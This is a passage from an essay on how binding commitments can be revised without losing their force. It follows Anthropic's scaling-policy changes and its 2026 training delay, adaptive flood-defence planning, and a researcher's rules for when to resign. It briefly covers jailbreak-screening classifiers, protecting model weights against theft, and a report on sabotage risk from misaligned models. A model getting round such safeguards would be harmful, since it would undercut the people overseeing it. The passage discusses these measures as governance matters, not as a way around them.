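She should also decide what would make her resign. Speaking for himself, Holden Karnofsky said he couldn't "draw a line in the sand" at which an AI company should stop (quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's post). If a model might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade anyone else to act. An employee can choose simpler lines, based on the company's conduct rather than the model's abilities. She might resign if the company blocks her from publishing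 a warning or asks her to mislead a regulator. She would recognise either event on the day it happened, whereas a line such as "leave if the company becomes reckless" would require a fresh judgement after months among colleagues who had decided to stay.

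## What did Anthropic's change to its scaling policy show about binding rules?

Companies can also decide in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic did so in September 2023, when it promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. That November, it delayed training its next model, although its policy no longer required this.

### A promise to pause, with exceptions

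Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, which are promises to put a stated safeguard in place, or stop, if an AI system reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to make it harder to misuse and steal. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left later levels largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them.

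Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version of its policy as a "public commitment to a concrete framework" and added that the framework would evolve. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company drew attention to its "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes equally firm wording from before the 2026 rewrite, when Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

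The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

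As an invented example, suppose Anthropic has five rivals that act independently. If each has a 1% chance of creating the emergency described in the first version, the chance that none does is 0.99^5, or 95%. If each has a 30% chance of passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the chance that none does is 0.7^5, or 17%. The promise to pause would read the same in both versions, but under the second Anthropic would be much less likely to have to keep it.

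Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline during the policy's first year. The next version allowed six months, to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The list had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, but outsiders had reason to wonder what Anthropic would do when a requirement became a serious burden.

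### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do research on the strongest models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

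The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready for a stronger model | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Start from strong safeguards and perhaps lower them | Start from weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
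| Protection against theft by governments | Expected at a later safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets target dates for what it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

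Anthropic released four more versions by July. In version 3.1, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about cluster thinking at GiveWell, helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give governments tested practices to copy, and help people agree on the risks.

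Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. In 2023 they expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, but the tests were much less informative than that. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make biological weapons was low. Nine months later, even after paying for a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused while this uncertain, governments would have seen a false alarm and some rivals would have seen an opportunity.

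He also thinks the old thresholds distorted the company's judgement. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, which could have damaged it severely. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Even honest staff would respond to such a penalty. Suppose that missing a dangerous model does 9 units of harm and adding safeguards to a harmless one does 1. Staff should declare the threshold crossed once they think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, because the expected harms are then equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the declaration instead forces a pause that does 9 units of harm when the model is harmless, they should wait until the chance is 50%. A harsher consequence therefore makes staff wait for stronger evidence,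 and people who stand to lose money from the pause may wait even longer.

One decision from February 2026 fits this account. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Caution was easy because crossing that capability threshold required the company only to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, not to stop.

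Karnofsky thinks the policy's clearest success was its defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic built classifiers, separate systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous biology and chemistry. Many teams had to help run them, deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, and decide who should be exempt. These teams were busy, but they treated the problem as urgent because the goal was published and had leadership's support. Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic would have achieved less without something like the policy, but he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

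The policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to hire and build more, and to limit how much data can leave its systems so that a thief can't quickly copy a model. But staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against a skilled employee with authorised access, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected dull, general improvements.

Staff had far fewer practical ways to work towards the levels after ASL-3. Meeting those levels would probably have required protecting models from the best-resourced governments, which RAND considers impossible at present without a government's help. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope for more time. Karnofsky concludes that a target works when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it will still be worth reaching if circumstances change.

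In February, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. This is some early evidence for Karnofsky's view that achievable targets get work done, although Anthropic chose the target and judged the result. The target doesn't replace the old promise, which was meant for the case where the necessary safeguards can't be achieved in time.

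### The people who relied on it

Anthropic's promise in its scaling policy was public, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people relied on it. Some accepted that the company could keep building stronger models because they believed it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Smart's castaway, by contrast, broke a secret promise to a dying friend, and nobody else's plans depended on it.

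Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was binding. He also cites an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing, and the original comments do read as a defence of a real commitment.

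Both critics object to what the change does to later promises, though neither wants Anthropic to keep a bad rule for its own sake. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz prefers an open change to a quiet one made on the day a model is ready. He also quotes Ruben Bloom, who says employees told him in 2022 not to worry because Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI forward. After it did, according to Bloom, they pointed to the scaling policy instead.

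Outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that its maker can rewrite. Karnofsky answers that this one was hard to rewrite, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. That shows the old text had some force inside the company. But outsiders couldn't see or take part in the struggle, and Anthropic eventually dropped the promise.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, though they had already doubted that it would ever pause. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think the best option was for Anthropic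 to admit that it wouldn't keep the promise and offer more information instead.

They still see weaknesses. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They suggest promises that it could easily have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap, or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. They also worry that other companies will retreat from their commitments as Anthropic did, but without publishing similar reports.

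### Rivals had exits too

Eleven other companies have adopted policies like Anthropic's. The largest of them, OpenAI, had already added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

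OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's was, because a rival must have released the system, not just be about to pass a threshold. But requiring safeguards "stronger than the other developer's" is a low standard if the other developer has almost none, so the clause relies heavily on OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was closer to what Anthropic later adopted. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Semafor reported that the heads of both companies had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic therefore gave up a stronger promise than these two rivals had made, and moved closer to their policies.

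### The delay of November 2026

The new policy was soon tested on one of its thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, as the company had, that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also that they had plausibly already crossed this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the figures in the unpublished version of the Risk Report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. When an estimate is this close to 2, small choices about measurement decide whether the threshold has been crossed, as Karnofsky had complained.

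On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. The policy now calls for detailed records of AI development, ambitious security research, tests of Claude's behaviour and an outside review, but not a pause.

Karnofsky had expected a similar threshold in the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. He thought Anthropic couldn't achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The company declared the new threshold met after doing so no longer obliged it to stop. That change may have influenced its decision, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument about incentives, but the declaration could also reflect faster progress.

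Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to projects such as alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

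As an experiment, Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who slows to 85 when he should stop.

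The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days for the training delay, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the delay disappears because Anthropic continues its other research, so it can start training in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

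The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

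Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is comparing the delay with a company's lead, while Lifland is estimating how much it postpones dangerous AI. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure also leaves out what the company achieves in those weeks. If better security prevented someone from stealing the next model, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

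### Did discretion deliver what the rule promised?

The November delay has a similar purpose to the old promise. Anthropic decided that its security and alignment weren't good enough for the next model, so it waited. But the old policy would have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready. This time it has announced the month when it plans to start again, and it hasn't published a test that the safeguards must pass first.

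The old policy might not have produced a longer pause, or any pause at all, because Anthropic could have used the escape clause or judged that the model fell just short of the threshold. It is therefore fairer to compare the six weeks with what the company would actually have done under the old policy, which nobody knows, than with the years the policy's text might have required.

Outsiders also can't be sure how much the delay set Anthropic back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A third suggested that Chinese companies had fallen behind, which would make a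 delay less of a competitive risk than it was in February. If he is right, Anthropic may have become more cautious because it faced less competition, and might become less cautious if a rival caught up.

The researcher with the job offer was looking for this kind of evidence, a company that had delayed something at its own expense. If Anthropic made the offer, the announcement alone shouldn't sway her much, because a bad company might also announce a delay, for publicity or because it wasn't ready to train. The delay would be stronger evidence if she learned that expensive computers had stood idle, or that the 100 staff were still working on safety a year later.

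Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important by doing so. A six-week pause is probably too short to count, but it is more than he had reason to expect from a company that had just dropped its promise.

Anthropic's experience shows little about binding rules in general, because its rule was never fully binding. Anthropic wrote the rule, interpreted it and could change it, whereas a bank can't rewrite its own leverage limit. It also dropped the promise before it had to pause, so the promise was never tested. The case is evidence against relying on a company's promise to stop when only the company can enforce it. It also shows that a company can slow down without such a promise, at least when its leaders and many of its staff are worried about the danger. Karnofsky accepts that the same freedom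 would let a less worried company do nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development but writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind, whereas the thresholds in its 2023 scaling policy were public.

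## How can a rule be revised without losing its force?

A rule that nobody revises goes out of date. But someone who revises her rule whenever it gets in her way will act as if she had no rule, because she changes it each time a fresh calculation disagrees with it. Some of Anthropic's critics thought the company had revised its rule because it had become inconvenient when it dropped its promise to pause, while Karnofsky thought that keeping the promise would have meant following an outdated rule.

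Suppose the researcher's sceptical colleague agrees that her new conditions are strict enough, and the researcher starts the one-year job in January 2027. By the summer she will know far more about the company, so she may have good reasons to change her rule about when to resign. But she will also have a salary and new friends, and will find it easier to fool herself about whether her reasons are good.

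### Writing down what the rule depends on

She can decide beforehand which changes in the world would justify changing the rule. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method for doing this, which RAND developed for the US Army's long-range planning. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning claims about the future that would change the plan considerably if they were false. The researcher assumes that managers act on serious objections and that the university will hold her post open.
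2. Work out which assumptions could fail within the period the plan covers. The university has signed an agreement, so that assumption is fairly safe for a year. The managers could change at any time.
3. Choose a signpost for each vulnerable assumption, such as what happens to each objection she raises.
4. Look for shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if that would be welcome). She could ask her manager to answer every objection in writing.
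5. Look for hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption's failure. Planners imagine a plausible world in which it has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done. She would probably wish she had saved some money.

Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Water planners rarely have to worry about faked signposts, but a company that wants to keep her could tell her that her objections had made a difference even if they hadn't, so she should keep her own record of what the company did.

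A signpost is of little use without a planned response. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) therefore maps which actions could follow which. Each action has a tipping point, at which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. In the paper's illustration, the current policy stops meeting its targets after four years. Two of the four replacements would work for the next century, one would fail in a particular scenario, and one would last only about five years. A planner can still choose the last one but must be ready to switch again soon.

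She also has to act before the tipping point, because preparing the next action takes time. If the university needs three months' notice of the researcher's return, and her contract ends on 31 December, she has to decide by the end of September.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) recommends signposts that people can measure, that give reliable warning in time, and that will convince whoever has to act. These aims can conflict. Global sea level gives an earlier signal than flood damage because fewer other things affect it, but flood damage is more likely to convince a minister. Similarly, the researcher might hear early that the company has brought a release date forward, but that could mean many things, whereas an ignored objection comes later and is harder to explain away.

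### How London moved its deadlines

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected London from tidal floods since the 1980s. The Environment Agency, which runs it, published a plan for the estuary in 2012. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a fixed routine in which it checks signposts, such as the number of homes at risk and the condition of the defences, every five years and updates the plan every ten.

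The first full update, in 2023, changed several dates. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the defences upstream of the barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065, and the agency has to choose the barrier's replacement by 2040 instead of 2050. The agency had favoured two options, but their advantage over the others had shrunk, so it kept all the options open.

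The dates may have to move again. In August 2026, the IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that officials expect to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes the change to the gates being used more often than anyone had anticipated. The agency's timetable allows 30 years between choosing a replacement and having it in operation, so the agency would have to make that choice sometime between 2020 and 2030. The next ten-yearly update, due in about 2033, would come too late, although the agency already planned to reassess the options by 2030. A review schedule therefore needs triggers that can bring a decision forward.

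The Dutch government reviews its flood and water plans every six years, and a group of ten experts also watches for signs that the plans need changing sooner. Haasnoot and colleagues report that some of the people consulted thought the six-yearly review made this monitoring unnecessary. The London case suggests that they were wrong. DutchNews (2026) reported in September that the latest review called for spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%.

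Neither case proves that adaptive planning works. Dewar and colleagues admit that following a single plan over time can't show this without a competing plan to compare it with, and London can't try two plans side by side on its one estuary. Both governments also learned that they needed to do more, and sooner, so the cases don't show whether a review procedure would stop people from weakening a rule because it had become inconvenient.

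### How often to review

A simple model shows what the right interval depends on. Suppose each review costs K, and an outdated rule does more harm the longer it goes without one, so that t months after a review it costs ct per month. Over an interval of T months, these staleness costs add up to cT²/2. Adding the cost of one review and dividing by T gives

average cost per month = K/T + cT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + c/2, is zero, which gives

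T = √(2K/c)

With K = 4 and c = 0.5, the best interval is √16, or four months. If the rule goes out of date four times as fast (c = 2), the best interval is two months.

| Months between reviews | Average cost if c = 0.5 | Average cost if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 3.33 | 12.33 |

The researcher doesn't need precise figures to choose how often to review the rule. An interval half or twice as long as the best one increases the total loss by only 25%, but reviewing yearly leads to large losses if the rule goes out of date quickly. She could check assumptions about what AI can do every two months and assumptions about her employer less often.

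The model leaves out the most important danger here, that each review gives her a chance to loosen the rule for a bad reason. Suppose this happens in 10% of reviews and does 120 units of harm. The expected loss from each review then rises from 4 units to 4 + (0.10 × 120) = 16, and the best interval between reviews rises from four months to eight. More trustworthy reviews can be held more often. If a safeguard cut the chance to 2.5%, the expected loss would be 7 units and the best interval would be about five months.

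A rule also seldom goes stale as smoothly as the model assumes. A company can replace its head of safety in a day, and the researcher should respond before the next review. Triggers let her respond to sudden changes she foresaw, while scheduled reviews let her catch slow changes and assumptions she forgot to list.

### How much should the rules cover?

Reviews also take less work when there are fewer rules. In *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (2009), Jason Davis, Kathleen Eisenhardt and Christopher Bingham simulated firms that pursued a stream of business opportunities. The firms relied partly on set rules, which were efficient but inflexible, and improvised the rest. A moderate amount of structure worked best. As the market became less predictable, the best amount fell, and the range that worked well narrowed. But too little structure hurt firms more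 than too much.

These simulation results favour using a short set of rules in an unpredictable field, and keeping a doubtful rule instead of dropping it. The support is weak because the results don't come from real firms. The simulated firms were also trying to capture as many opportunities as they could, so the results are a poor guide to rules meant to prevent a disaster. The model also left out managers who wanted to loosen a rule for their own benefit.

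### Safeguards against convenient changes

Fixed review dates stop the researcher from calling a review on the day the company offers her a promotion. They help less if the company knows the dates, since it can make the offer a week before a review.

She could therefore add that no loosening applies to a case that has already come up. Suppose the company holds back one of her warnings for six weeks, citing legal checks, and she is tempted to decide that this doesn't count as blocking it. She would have to apply the old wording this time and could change it only for later warnings. If the legal checks are genuine, she might resign needlessly, which is a serious loss when she has only one such job. The safeguard also fails for rules that cause problems constantly. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy was distorting its work every day, so waiting until no case was pending would have meant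 never changing it. For such rules, a fixed delay of, say, three months before any loosening takes effect would work better. Karnofsky himself preferred to change the policy early, partly because a change at the last possible moment would have set a worse example for rivals.

It is reasonable to make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten if the temptation is mainly to loosen it, but this also makes rules stricter over time, whatever the evidence. Suppose that over several years the researcher has five good reasons to tighten her rules and five equally good ones to loosen them. If every tightening passes but only two of the loosenings do, she ends up three steps stricter even though the reasons were balanced. Strict rules can do harm too, for example by making her resign in a panic when she could still have prevented a bad outcome. To limit the drift toward strictness, she could tighten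 a rule on her own at any time but let the change lapse at the next review unless someone else confirms it.

That other person's consent is probably the strongest safeguard, as long as he doesn't share her interests. But someone who opposes all such jobs may refuse every request to loosen the rule. Before she gives him a veto, she should ask him what evidence would change his mind, and choose someone else if he can't think of any.

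Publishing the reasons for changing a rule lets other people judge them. Karnofsky saw a mild version of this at Anthropic, which had published a report explaining its safeguards against misuse. When staff proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk but didn't rule them out. However, a clever person can write a good justification for almost anything, and a researcher explaining a change may have to leave out confidential facts.

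### Karnofsky's objection

All these safeguards make rules harder to change, and Karnofsky objects that a presumption against change protects bad rules along with good ones. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons. He accepts some friction in changing policies, but less than the year it took to rewrite Anthropic's. He also says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat loosening it as dishonourable. If others feel the same way, a strong presumption against change will lead to weaker rules from the start.

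Making a rule harder to change doesn't by itself separate good reasons for changing it from bad ones. But the alternative is to judge each change on its merits, and people often adopt firm rules because they don't trust themselves to do that.

Listing a rule's assumptions in advance makes it easier to revise the rule without weakening it. If a signpost shows that a listed assumption has failed, the rule's maker should be able to change it quickly, because she named that reason before she had anything to gain from it. If the rule has only become more burdensome, she should have to wait and get consent before changing it. Anthropic, for example, could have written in 2023 that its promise assumed tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Outsiders would then have known what might end the promise, and could have relied on it less.

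The list of assumptions has to be specific, because one such as "conditions remain favourable" would justify any change. Nobody can list everything, so it should still be possible to change the rule for an unlisted reason at a scheduled review, with all the safeguards in place.

### The researcher's rule card

The researcher expects to make about five written objections during the year. Suppose a good company has a 20% chance of rejecting each one and a bad company has a 70% chance, independently of the others. The chance of at least two rejections is then 26% at a good company and 97% at a bad one. The chances of at least three are 6% and 84%, respectively. Two rejections justify an early review but are too weak a signal to resign over. Three are a strong enough signal for her to leave, if her guesses about the two kinds of company are roughly right.

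| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Resign at once if the company blocks a warning or asks for help in misleading a regulator. Otherwise leave on 31 December 2027, unless a review has approved a second year. |
| Reason | A salary and months among colleagues who decided to stay will make it hard to judge fairly whether to stay. |
| Assumptions | Most of the work is safety work. Managers act on serious objections. The university holds the post open. |
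| Signposts | Hours spent on safety work, logged weekly. The company's response to each written objection, and what it then did. The university's written confirmation before each review. |
| Triggers and next moves | Less than half the hours on safety work for two months, two rejected objections, or no confirmation from the university: hold a review within two weeks. Three rejected objections: give notice. |
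| Preparation | Save six months' living costs. Ask the manager to answer objections in writing. |
| Review dates | 1 May and 1 September 2027. Decide about a second year by 30 September, because the university needs three months' notice. |
| Who must agree | The sceptical colleague, before any loosening. She can tighten the rule alone, but the change lapses at the next review unless he confirms it. |
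| Limits on changes | No loosening applies to anything that has already happened. She publishes each change with her reasons, leaving out only confidential facts, which she marks as missing. |
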